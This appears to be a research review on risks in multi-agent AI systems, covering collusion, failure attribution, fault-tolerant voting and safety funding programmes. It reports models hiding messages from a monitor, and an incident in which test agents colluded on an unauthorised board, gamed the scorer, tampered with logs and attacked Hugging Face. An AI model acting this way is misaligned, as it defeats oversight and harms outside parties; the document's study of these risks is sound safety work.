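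Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, but not conflict or collusion, to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. More capable agents may do more damage when they conflict or collude.

### Agents that serve different people

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. Such conflict does not require hostility. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This causes little trouble if one assistant does it, but if everyone's assistant does, the restaurants are fully booked and half empty. The failure occurs even though each assistant is aligned with its own user.

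Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if the group took too much. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource going in only 54% of runs. A model tested alone would not have to compete with other agents for the resource.

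*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures among agents that work for different parties and cannot see one another's data. The shop's planner might never discover that the payment company's agent can reverse a double charge, or it might ask for the right repair and the other agent might change the scope of the request. Some failures common in ordinary teams, such as a reset of the shared conversation, cannot occur here because these agents don't share one.

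In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that a company that runs all the agents in a system can inspect and change any of them. When its agents interact with another company's, some failures arise from the interaction, and neither company can correct them alone.

### Cooperation nobody wanted

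Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to be competing or checking one another. In 2017 many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices automatically. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues, who summarise the study, take this as strong evidence that the programs learned to keep prices high. The finding does not show that the programs exchanged messages or that anyone intended the result. Each program could have passed a test of whether it set profitable prices.

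Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. Motwani and colleagues asked one model to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the test measured whether they could, not how likely they were to do it unprompted. In the shop, the reviewer is there to disagree with the coder. If the two could signal to each other secretly, the owner would have a record full of approvals but no real check on the coder's work.

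### Are these categories distinct?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has been influential, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from published lists of AI risks, uses the same three failure modes for its multi-agent category. They differ in whether the agents' goals coincide and whether people want the agents to cooperate. These criteria separate the cases well in theory, but they are hard to apply because an investigator seldom knows an agent's goals.

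Suppose the reviewer approves a faulty edit to the payment code. The record contains the fault and the approval, and at least four explanations are consistent with it.

| What happened | Category |
|---|---|
| The coder wrote "tests pass", meaning the layout tests, and the reviewer thought it meant all of them | Miscoordination |
| The reviewer belongs to an outside firm that earns a fee for each approval | Conflict |
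| Training rewarded both models for approved edits, so the reviewer lets faults through | Collusion |
| Neither model can recognise this kind of fault | None of the three |

The definitions overlap as well. Hammond and colleagues say miscoordination can occur between agents whose goals are similar but not identical, so the boundary between miscoordination and conflict is a matter of degree. They also count agents with fully shared goals as colluding if people would object to what they do together. Errors that travel down a chain and blind spots that models share fall outside the three categories and among seven "risk factors", such as network effects and private information. Hammond and colleagues say these factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The driving experiment falls under miscoordination and two of the risk factors.

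The three categories are therefore more useful before an accident than after one. An owner who asks whether the reviewer gains anything from approving bad edits might change how he pays for reviews, but sorting past failures into them would require guessing at motives. Reid and colleagues group systems by who governs the agents, which an investigator can usually learn from contracts, although knowing this is less helpful for explaining why the agents failed.

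### Behaviour that spreads through a group

A habit that is rare in one agent can take over a group if agents copy one another. Suppose each agent that adopts a shortcut describes it to four others, and each of those has a 20% chance of adopting it. Every adopter then leads to 0.8 more on average, and the shortcut dies out after reaching about five agents. If the chance is 30%, every adopter leads to 1.2 more on average, and the shortcut can spread through the whole group. Someone testing a single agent would see little difference between 20% and 30%. The test also wouldn't measure how many other agents each one talks to, which depends on how the owner connects them.

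Harmful instructions can spread very quickly between agents. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image was enough to spread such instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take 20 steps and reaching two million would take 21.

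A group's behavior can also drift over time. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of agents play a game in which cooperating helped everyone, then let each new generation inherit the strategies that had worked. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. The models had similar capabilities at the start, so a capability test would not have predicted which groups would become less cooperative.

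### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and a large group attacked Hugging Face.

In August, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They looked at events from 26 June, before the period OpenAI treated as part of the incident.

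Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days researching together how to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some of this work included attempts to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a technology company's blog, reports that there were more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 per agent, and that about 700 agents, a little under 60% of those on the board, took part in the attack. At least one agent refused to join after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

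The investigators concluded from transcripts that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. According to noze, 7% of those transcripts had been spoofed, so the agents' stated reasons are useful evidence of their motive but not proof.

The message board probably mattered because it let one agent's discovery reach all the others. If each agent working alone had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a cheat, a test of one agent would almost certainly show nothing. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one finds it would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the calculation fits how quickly a single cheat spread to the whole test. Because this was an accident and not an experiment, there was no comparison group without a board, so we don't know how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face anyway.

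People still disagree about what the incident means. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. A reader replied that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. The two views are compatible, and the reader's is not very reassuring, because if ordinary effort on a test leads hundreds of agents to attack an outside company, other difficult tasks might produce similar behaviour without any hostile aim.

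It is also unclear what in training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that, after incidents of this kind, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether instances of a model colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, far longer than six days. Critics also objected that OpenAI had set restrictive terms for the investigators' access. The report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

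This was collusion as Hammond and colleagues define it, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI wanted them to work separately. The behaviour also spread, and containment failed.

### What failed runs look like

The most widely used study of ordinary failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They read more than 150 records of multi-agent runs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and grouped the failures into 14 kinds. They then extended the analysis to more than 200 runs from seven systems. Six popular systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, but these rates can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks differed.

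About 42% of the failures came from the design of the system or the instructions, 37% from misalignment between agents, and 21% from inadequate checking of results. Many of these failures could also happen to a single agent, such as ignoring the task description or repeating finished steps, which count as design failures, and acting differently from its own stated reasoning, which counts as misalignment between agents. The study is good evidence that these systems failed often, but it does not show that having several agents caused most of the failures.

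When three annotators first labelled five runs separately, their agreement on the categories was 0.24 on the same kind of scale, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. They discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions, and after three rounds on new runs they reached 0.88. This shows that trained people can apply the final definitions consistently, at least when they helped to write them. The dataset has since grown to 1,642 runs, all labelled by a language model. According to its description, *MAD*, the file of human labels contains only 19 runs.

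Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is harder than naming the failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators familiar with multi-agent systems read complete records of failed runs. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive. If the shop's planner writes a vague plan, the coder guesses wrongly and the reviewer misses the mistake, there may be no single right answer.

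Some failures leave little trace. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search the records of 1,828 runs for hidden failures in how agents worked. It found 383 in 165 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, and one in 42 runs of ChatDev on multiple-choice questions, though the tasks may explain the difference as well as the systems do. Two people who checked a sample of 45 runs found 21 hidden failures that the model had missed, so the totals are probably too low.

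A dataset also cannot show failures that its runs had little chance to produce. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 runs from the same collection for one kind of clash between agents using shared data at the same time. It found none, which puts the rate below about 0.6%. But those runs recorded conversations and tool use, with little sign of agents changing the same data at once. If the shop had two coders that opened the same file at once, the second to save might erase the first one's repair, and the 600 runs give no reason to think this would be rare.

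Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough to prevent these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. Their runs used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old, so the conjecture needs testing on current models. Newer models probably make fewer format errors and repeat fewer steps. But greater skill would not give agents with different owners the same interests, and the agents that coordinated on the message board were already skilled.

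### When several models do better than one

Several models can outperform one. Anthropic's three-agent harness produced a playable game, while the single agent did not. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes splitting work into small steps and having several agents agree on each step.

Majority voting works well when agents make errors independently. If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. But if a shared cause makes all five wrong on 1% of questions, the majority's error rate can't fall below 1%. Voting also makes answers worse when each agent is wrong more often than right. If three agents each independently get a question right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

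A check works much better if the checker has information that the author lacked. Automatic tests that run the shop's checkout can reveal a wrong price even if every model in the team has judged the code correct. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found something similar with single agents when they ran a coding agent on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations. Some configurations instructed the agent not to submit an answer unless its own check was convincing. These instructions had little effect on how the agent checked its work, but a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. A reviewer that can run the code is therefore probably more useful than one with stricter instructions, although the study did not test teams.

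Extra reviewers also block more good edits. If any one of three can block an edit, and each independently rejects 5% of good edits, the shop loses about 14% of its good edits or pays someone to look at them again. The owner might accept that for edits where a missed fault could expose card numbers, but probably not for a change of button colour.

A fair comparison between a multi-agent system and a single model has to give both the same resources. Cemri and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often do little better than keeping the best of several attempts by one model. The comparison also needs repeated runs. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variation in their agent's scores came from rerunning the same configuration, so one good game from a team and one bad game from a single agent is weak evidence that the team is better. Systems that learn how to arrange their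 own agents also need repeated training, because training can produce a different arrangement each time. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) therefore reports three separate rounds of training and testing for every setting.

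## What do the agendas propose for systems of many models?

Most of the research the agendas request concerns a single model or agent. Only one of the 15 challenges in DARPA's first list for AI Forge is about multi-agent systems. It falls under adversarial robustness and concerns agents or messages that an enemy has subverted. None of the titles in the second-round list is about such systems.

### Which agendas cover groups of agents?

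DARPA's one challenge on groups of agents describes how an enemy might take over one agent to feed false information to the others, or take over several and coordinate them. DARPA wants rules for cooperation that work even when some members are untrustworthy, incentives that resist manipulation, and defences that find and isolate a compromised agent while the system runs. The other agents should still be able to complete the mission.

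Three more challenges are relevant to groups of models. The one on provenance covers AI agents that write code, generate training data or retrain other models. DARPA wants to stop errors from cascading between these agents, which can happen even without an attacker. But the agents work one after another, and the challenge does not mention agents that respond to one another during a task. In the challenge on interpreting agents, DARPA calls for explanations "at the system level", but the system described has its own goals, plans, tools and memory, and sounds more like one agent than a team. In the challenge on long runs, DARPA asks for verifiable records of a system's interactions, which the owner of a team of agents could use too.

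Several teams at the AI Security Institute plan work on groups of models, though its agenda has no section on them. One team will study systems of several agents, because they may show abilities and behaviour that a single agent does not. Another will test whether AI systems that are not allowed to communicate could still coordinate. They might hide messages in ordinary text, or each might choose the option it expects the others to choose. For example, two copies of the shop's coder might both act at midnight because it is an obvious time.

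The institute's control team is considering software that paraphrases messages between agents to remove any hidden codes. Paraphrasing could also destroy useful information, as happened when GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles. Most of this work concerns agents that might act against their operators, and much less concerns agents that misunderstand each other.

Song and colleagues pay more attention to ordinary failures. They note that a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. They also suggest dividing a capable system into narrow components that have no information about one another, then monitoring what passes between them. This would make it harder for the components to work together against the operator. It could also cause misunderstandings, because a coding component with no information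 about the planning component is less likely to interpret an ambiguous plan correctly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done few experiments on such designs.

Schmidt Sciences has the fullest list of questions about groups of models, with six of the 38 sets of questions in its agenda devoted to them. It asks how to measure traits that appear mainly in interaction, such as coerciveness or partiality, whether agents could combine to create a dangerous ability that none has alone, and whether competition could gradually weaken habits of cooperation. It says little about which methods might answer these questions.

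The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report by Hammond and colleagues on miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Schmidt Sciences cites it, as do Song and colleagues, so their interest in the subject is not independent of it. Britain's ARIA has a programme, Scaling Trust, on how agents that represent different people could negotiate and coordinate securely.

The table summarises what research in each area has to do as systems grow.

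| | One model | One agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test its answers and refusals | Test long tasks under changing conditions | Test how members affect one another |
| Interpretability | Find the internal causes of an output | Trace plans, tool use and memory | Follow a cause from one agent to another |
| Control | Train it to ask when unsure | Limit its permissions and monitor its actions | Keep the group safe when members fail, conflict or collude |

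The agendas offer the least on interpretability for systems of many agents. Schmidt Sciences comes closest to addressing it when it asks how local failures spread through a network.

### Why is the whole system hard to test?

The evaluator first has to decide where the shop's system ends. The payment company's agent is not part of it, but the planner may ask that agent to reverse a double charge. Some customers may soon have agents that file complaints for them. If she leaves these outside agents out of the test, she will miss failures that arise between them and the shop's agents, but if she includes them, she will be testing agents that other people own and can change without telling her.

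The shop's own agents change too. Suppliers replace their models, and agents save notes that affect what they do later. If a reviewer notes that the coder is reliable, it might check the coder's edits less carefully next month.

The number of possible systems also grows quickly. Suppose the owner adds a fourth agent to answer customers and has the same five candidate models for every role. He could build 5⁴, or 625, different systems. Running each 100 times would take 62,500 runs, or about 14 months at ten minutes a run if the evaluator did them one at a time. If a developer then updated one of the five models, she would have to retest every system that used it in any role:

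5⁴ − 4⁴ = 369

She could save most of this work if failures came from pairs of models. She numbers the models from 0 to 4 and calls the planner's number a and the coder's number b. For each of the 25 choices of a and b, she gives the reviewer model a + b and the fourth agent model a + 2b, subtracting 5 as many times as needed to bring each total below 5. For any two roles, these 25 systems include every pairing of models, and testing them takes 2,500 runs. However, for any three roles they include only 25 of the 125 possible combinations, so she would miss four out of five failures that needed three particular models in particular roles.

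Testing one role at a time would take even fewer runs, but the best choice for one part of a system can depend on the others. Wiedmann and colleagues found this even with single agents. In more than 18,000 runs of one kind of agent on four tasks, extra time helped mainly when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

### Simulations and substitutions

Testers can observe agents interacting in a simulation without putting outsiders at risk. The AI Security Institute has released an early version of ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces where it plans to test both groups of monitors and measures against collusion. Simulations are limited because their designers have to decide how the outside world behaves. Song and colleagues note that failures between agents often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory, so they also call for theory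 and field tests.

Testers can also remove or replace one agent and see what changes. Suppose the shop has two reviewers, the testers give different teams the same hundred bugs, and luck doesn't affect the results.

| Reviewers in the team | Bugs repaired cleanly |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70 |
| First only | 80 |
| Second only | 80 |
| Both | 81 |

Removing just one reviewer from the full team reduces the number of repairs by one, so each reviewer looks almost useless. Removing both reduces it by 11. The evaluator can see that the reviewers do the same job only if she also tests the team with both removed. She would need to test 16 teams to cover every subset of a four-agent team, and 1,024 for a ten-agent team.

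A gentler method leaves every agent in place and unchanged, but disrupts the communication between them. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes software that does this at the same points in five systems. It can delay one agent's reply to another by about 15 seconds, return an error instead of a result, or send a task to the wrong agent. Sending a task to the wrong agent is informative only if that agent behaves differently from the intended one, so the test would show nothing if the shop had two identical reviewers and an edit went to the wrong one.

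These experiments can measure the group as a whole rather than any one member. For example, if the evaluator put a mistake into each of 100 plans and 40 faulty edits reached the live shop, the team would have stopped the other 60. She could use this number to compare teams with different members. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources, cites MultiAgentBench, which uses progress towards milestones to score how well agents collaborate or compete. The review also cites evidence that seemingly small choices in a benchmark's design can misstate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms. A collaboration score therefore needs the same checks as any other, including whether it predicts how the team performs on real work.

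### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

When a team of agents fails, its owner wants to know which agent to repair. Researchers have built tools that use the record of a failed run to identify the agent and the step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a tool identifies that exact step. Agent accuracy, the share in which it identifies the right agent, is easier to achieve. A coding agent may act 20 times in a run, so a tool that picks the wrong edit can still identify the right agent.

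Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced this task with Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were not good enough for practical use either.

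Tools have since improved. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that models how errors spread. It reports that this method was the most accurate of those compared at finding the step responsible for a failure, on both parts of Who&When. Every method was still markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the responsible agent. On some longer records, the new method and an earlier one that also relies on a fixed structure were less accurate at naming the agent, possibly because failures do not always follow the patterns such methods look for.

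Some researchers also count an answer as correct if it falls within a few steps of the right one. If a tool is always within three steps, a programmer checking a 200-step run has to read only seven of them. That would save her a lot of time, but those seven steps might include all three of the shop's agents, so she may still not know which one to replace.

The scores are uncertain. According to *DeFA* (2026), Who&When has 184 labelled failures. Even if those failures were independent, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

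*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failures whose causes are known without people having to judge them afterwards. To build it, researchers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. But a real failure may need several mistakes at once, and inserted errors may be easier to recognise than errors agents make on their own. The collection also leaves out the runs that succeeded despite the error, which are evidence of how teams recover.

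Some failures have several causes. When a vague plan, a wrong guess and a careless review combine to cause a failure, correcting any one of them would have prevented it. Attributing the failure to the earliest step means blaming the planner, but improving the reviewer might be cheaper.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows more than one step to be responsible for a failure, and asks models to explain each one and propose a better action. GPT-5.1 then grades the answers against people's combined judgements. The ranking of models stayed much the same when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but all three graders could still be biased towards explanations that merely sound right.

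These tools also start working only after a failure has happened. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro does not test whether anyone could have found a fault in the harness before the run, or predicted the failure during the run without too many false alarms. For the shop's owner, attribution is most useful as a source of hypotheses, which he can test by changing the suspected message and restarting the run.

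### Who sent the message?

To trace anything across agents, the owner needs to know which agent sent each message and on whose behalf. Song and colleagues call for common protocols that let AI agents prove their identity to online services, and for records of what the agents do. Schmidt Sciences wants a verifiable chain linking each action to a person or organisation. Koch and Wellbrock report that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is also working on identity and permissions.

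If the payment company's agent signs every message with a secret key, the shop can check that each message came from that agent and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature does not show that the message is true. If a fraudster tricks the agent into requesting a refund, the request will still have a valid signature.

Identities can also be too easy to create. If seven agents vote on a refund and one company owns four of them, that company decides the result, even though every agent has proved who it is. A rule that gives each organisation one vote would prevent this, but only if the identities show who owns each agent.

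Records help only with some rules. Koch and Wellbrock suggest four questions for deciding where to enforce a rule:

- Can the system observe the event in time?
- Is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- Can someone intervene early enough without defeating the task?
- Can an investigator reconstruct what happened afterwards?

In the shop, software can enforce a rule that refunds above £500 need a person's approval. It can't easily detect whether one reviewer copied the other's verdict, but an investigator might find out from the record. A person would have to judge whether the planner has misled the coder, because that may depend on context. Koch and Wellbrock base their questions on a review of existing work, and have not shown by experiment that companies using them have fewer failures.

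### Can a group tolerate faulty members?

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which many computers work together, have long designed rules that tolerate faulty or dishonest members. Suppose n agents vote on whether an edit may go live, and up to f of them may be faulty. Faulty agents may never reply, so the group has to be able to decide after n − f replies. But the f missing agents might be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies received could come from faulty agents. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which have to outnumber the faulty ones:

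n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

The group therefore needs four members to tolerate one faulty agent and seven to tolerate two. This guarantee covers every kind of fault, including deliberate lies, so DARPA has good reason to be interested in protocols for untrustworthy participants. However, the guarantee depends on assumptions that are reasonable for many groups of computers but not for a group of language models.

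One assumption is that no more than f members fail at once. Suppose each reviewer has a 1% chance of being faulty on a given edit. If the faults are independent, two or more of four reviewers will be faulty on about one in 1,700 edits. If half of each reviewer's faults come from a cause that affects them all, this rises to about one in 190. Adding three reviewers would cut the chance of exceeding the limit to about 1 in 29,000 with independent faults, but only to about 1 in 200 with the shared cause. Reviewers built on the same model are likely to share such causes.

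Another assumption is that a faulty member can't make an honest one faulty just by sending it a message. But a language model may treat text in a message as an instruction, whereas ordinary software treats the message as data. One manipulated agent could therefore persuade the others and push the number of faulty members above f during the vote. If all the agents use the same model, wording that works on one will probably work on the rest.

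A group can also agree on a wrong answer. In the classical problem, if all the honest members start with the same answer, the group has to settle on it. If four reviewers built on one model all believe that a faulty edit is safe, a correctly working protocol will approve it. Many classical systems also rely on healthy members giving identical outputs for the same input, so a different output reveals a fault. But two good plans for the same repair may be worded differently, so someone has to judge whether they mean the same thing. If that judge is another copy of the same model, it may share the members' mistakes.

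The owner could choose reviewers from different developers and use ordinary software to count their votes. That would reduce some shared faults, although the models' training data might still overlap. He would then have to measure how often the reviewers fail together, because that rate cannot be derived from a proof about the protocol.

### What is still missing?

DARPA's proposed defences are designed to find a subverted agent. If a planning agent writes "5" to mean 5% and a coding agent reads it as £5, neither has been subverted, so there is no such agent to isolate. Research on attackers will help with some accidents, since a system that still works when one agent lies can also work when one is honestly mistaken. It helps much less when every agent does its own job correctly but their work does not fit together. The agendas from Schmidt Sciences and from Song and colleagues both include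 failures of this kind, but neither specifies how to estimate their frequency in real use.

Systems whose agents belong to several organisations need different methods from the shop's own team of agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The shop's owner can test, record and stop his own three agents, but he can't run the payment company's agent on a hundred old bugs or read its private notes.

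In a shared test, each company could supply a working copy of its agent and promise to give notice before changing it. They would also have to agree which records to exchange after an accident. On the open internet, nobody could ask everyone to take part, so each company would have to limit what its own agents may accept from strangers.

To explain a failure in a system of several agents, an investigator has to trace the cause from one agent to the next and establish what information each agent had at the time. Current attribution tools mostly identify a single agent and a single step. Tools that look inside models are also hard to transfer between agents, because a probe that detects an idea in a planning agent's internal activity may not work on a coding agent built on a different model. If different companies own the agents, each may hold only part of the record. An investigator might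 then see that the planning agent sent a correct request and got back the wrong repair, but not what happened in between.

Someone also has to be responsible for the whole system, because every supplier could truthfully say that its own agent passed its tests. In the shop, the owner chose and connected the agents, so it is reasonable to expect him to test them together. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be no such person unless a contract names one. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk they cover, and acknowledge that no existing actor is responsible for some of those risks.

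Once a problem is known, someone has to be responsible for dealing with it. Song and colleagues point out that the danger from worrying behaviour in an AI system depends partly on whether the company has a process for telling its senior managers. A network of companies would need an equivalent, such as a shared contact who could tell all of them to disconnect an agent.

### Would better single agents solve the problem?

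A sceptic could argue that funders should improve individual agents because most of these problems would then disappear. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would increase the chance that 50 steps all succeed from about 61% to about 95%. Better models also make fewer formatting mistakes and should be better at noticing an ambiguous plan. Many of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found in teams could happen to a single agent too. A good enough agent might do the planning, coding and reviewing alone, so the shop would not need a team.

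This is a strong argument about teams that one company runs. It also fits the evidence that several agents often do little better than repeated attempts by one. But an agent's reliability depends only partly on its model. Wiedmann and colleagues compared three models from the same family, the largest with about 11 times as many parameters as the smallest. In their main experiments, the information they gave the agent affected its results more than the choice of model did. In a team, other agents supply much of that information, so a better coding agent may still fail if the planning agent leaves something out.

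The argument is much weaker when agents serve different people. A more capable agent may be better at getting its own user every restaurant reservation in town, which makes the problem worse for everyone else. If every company switched to the same better model, their agents could also share more blind spots. Although the shop's owner can replace his own team with a single agent, he can't stop his customers and suppliers from using theirs.

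Researchers could test the sceptic's claim about teams by giving a single agent and a team the same tasks and budget, then repeating the comparison with several generations of models. If the team's extra failures shrank towards zero as the models improved, funders could leave most of the problem within companies to the developers. Researchers would need a separate experiment, with agents that have different owners and partly conflicting goals, to find out whether this also holds between companies.

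## How is the research paid for and carried out?

Comparing teams of agents with single agents over several generations of models would take years, but AI Forge funds only 12-month projects. The programme also limits who can lead a project and how many ideas a university can submit. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has funded researchers in eight countries, but its second round did not open as planned.

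### From abstract to demonstration

AI Forge lists 129 participating institutions, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the University of Central Arkansas. Each may submit one abstract per round, on one challenge. If a university submits two, the reviewers evaluate only the first that meets the rules. A university team that wants to build a tool to trace failures like the shop's deleted price check therefore competes with its own colleagues for the university's one submission before it competes with other institutions.

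In June 2026, DARPA accepted only one response from each university to a request for information. It published the request on 1 June, and the national deadline was 22 June. *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), from the University of Colorado Boulder, gave the university's researchers until 16 June to describe their expertise.

The team sends an abstract of up to five pages, along with CVs, a cost estimate and a letter of endorsement from the university. Riverside Research handles the submissions and passes them to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day. The teams generally pay for their own travel. After the council picks the winners, Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university and the 12-month projects begin. Each project's leader has to spend at least 20% of her working time on it. At the end, the team demonstrates its results to the council.

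Open licensing should allow people outside the programme to repeat the experiments, though nobody is required to. AI Forge wants teams to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A company could therefore put the failure-tracing tool in its own product without paying the university. In its June request, DARPA told universities unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond. This is a reasonable condition for public money, though it may put off researchers who hope to start a company.

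DARPA's June request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave an expected cost of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. The first round then set a cap of $1.5 million, which covers salaries, tuition, travel, subcontractors and the university's overhead. If the university adds 50 cents of overhead to every dollar the team spends, the team has $1 million for the work. The cap excludes cloud computing, and DARPA did not say whether its earlier range included it, so the maximum may have fallen by less than half.

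Cloud computing could be a large part of the cost. Tracing one deleted price check by restarting the shop's coder took about 160 partial runs. At that rate, tracing 500 failures would take 80,000 runs, or $400,000 at $5 each. AI Forge sets no limit on computing for a project, but asks each team for a realistic estimate and a justification.

### The $40 million and the first awards

In October 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced an agreement with the NSF to collaborate on research. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the announcement, which lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the first areas of joint interest. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* gives the same figure and dates the announcement to 8 October.

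The department did not say how many years the $40 million covers or how much each agency will pay. At $1.5 million each, it would pay for 26 projects, but DARPA said in June that it expected "several" awards a year, so the money probably either covers more than one year or also pays for computing and administration.

The winners of the first round were not public months after the programme began. AI Forge listed no active projects in late August, and DARPA's programme page mentioned no awards in late October, after the second list of challenges had come out. Universities deciding what to propose next therefore could not see what kind of project the council had preferred. A university whose proposal is rejected can revise it and try again, provided it still fits a current challenge.

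### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in the summer of 2025. The UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects, on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The fund totals about £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project.

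The project also offers cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. It invites applications from several disciplines, including cognitive science. Private funders may invest in companies that turn alignment research into products, whereas AI Forge asks its teams to give their software away.

The project lists 16 backers.

| Kind of backer | Names |
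|---|---|
| Government bodies and public funders | UK AI Security Institute; Canadian AI Safety Institute; Australia's AI Safety Institute; UKRI; ARIA |
| AI and cloud companies | OpenAI; Anthropic; Microsoft; Amazon Web Services |
| Research organisations, philanthropies and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR); Schmidt Sciences; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

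In February the government said a second round would open that summer. By mid-August the project had closed to applications, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The money may have run out, because the government said in February that £27 million was available, and the institute later reported awarding more than that in the first round alone.

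Canada has made some smaller grants. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, reports that two of its researchers will each receive $165,000 (presumably Canadian dollars) for one year, with an option to extend for another, as well as computing resources. The money comes from the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has the same initials as the American CAISI. Bei Jiang will use statistical methods from other fields to estimate language model failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Linglong Kong will test whether further training while a model is in use can correct bad behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, as it develops. The programme also funds two researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto.

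These programmes' totals can't be compared directly, because the £27 million was awarded in a single round, while the $40 million covers an unknown period and may include other costs. The sizes of individual awards are also hard to compare, since AI Forge's $1.5 million is a maximum and the £450,000 is an average.

### Testing inside government

Governments also employ researchers directly. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and says they have "priority access to top models". Its researchers can start testing a new model without writing a proposal or waiting for a Pitch Day. University teams bring a wider range of expertise, but their grants do not guarantee the same access.

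FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a testbed that the US Department of Energy developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Electricity companies, grid operators, suppliers and researchers can upload a model, attack it, and measure how easily an attacker could manipulate it or extract information from it. Because the attacks are the same for every model, a grid operator can compare models before choosing one.

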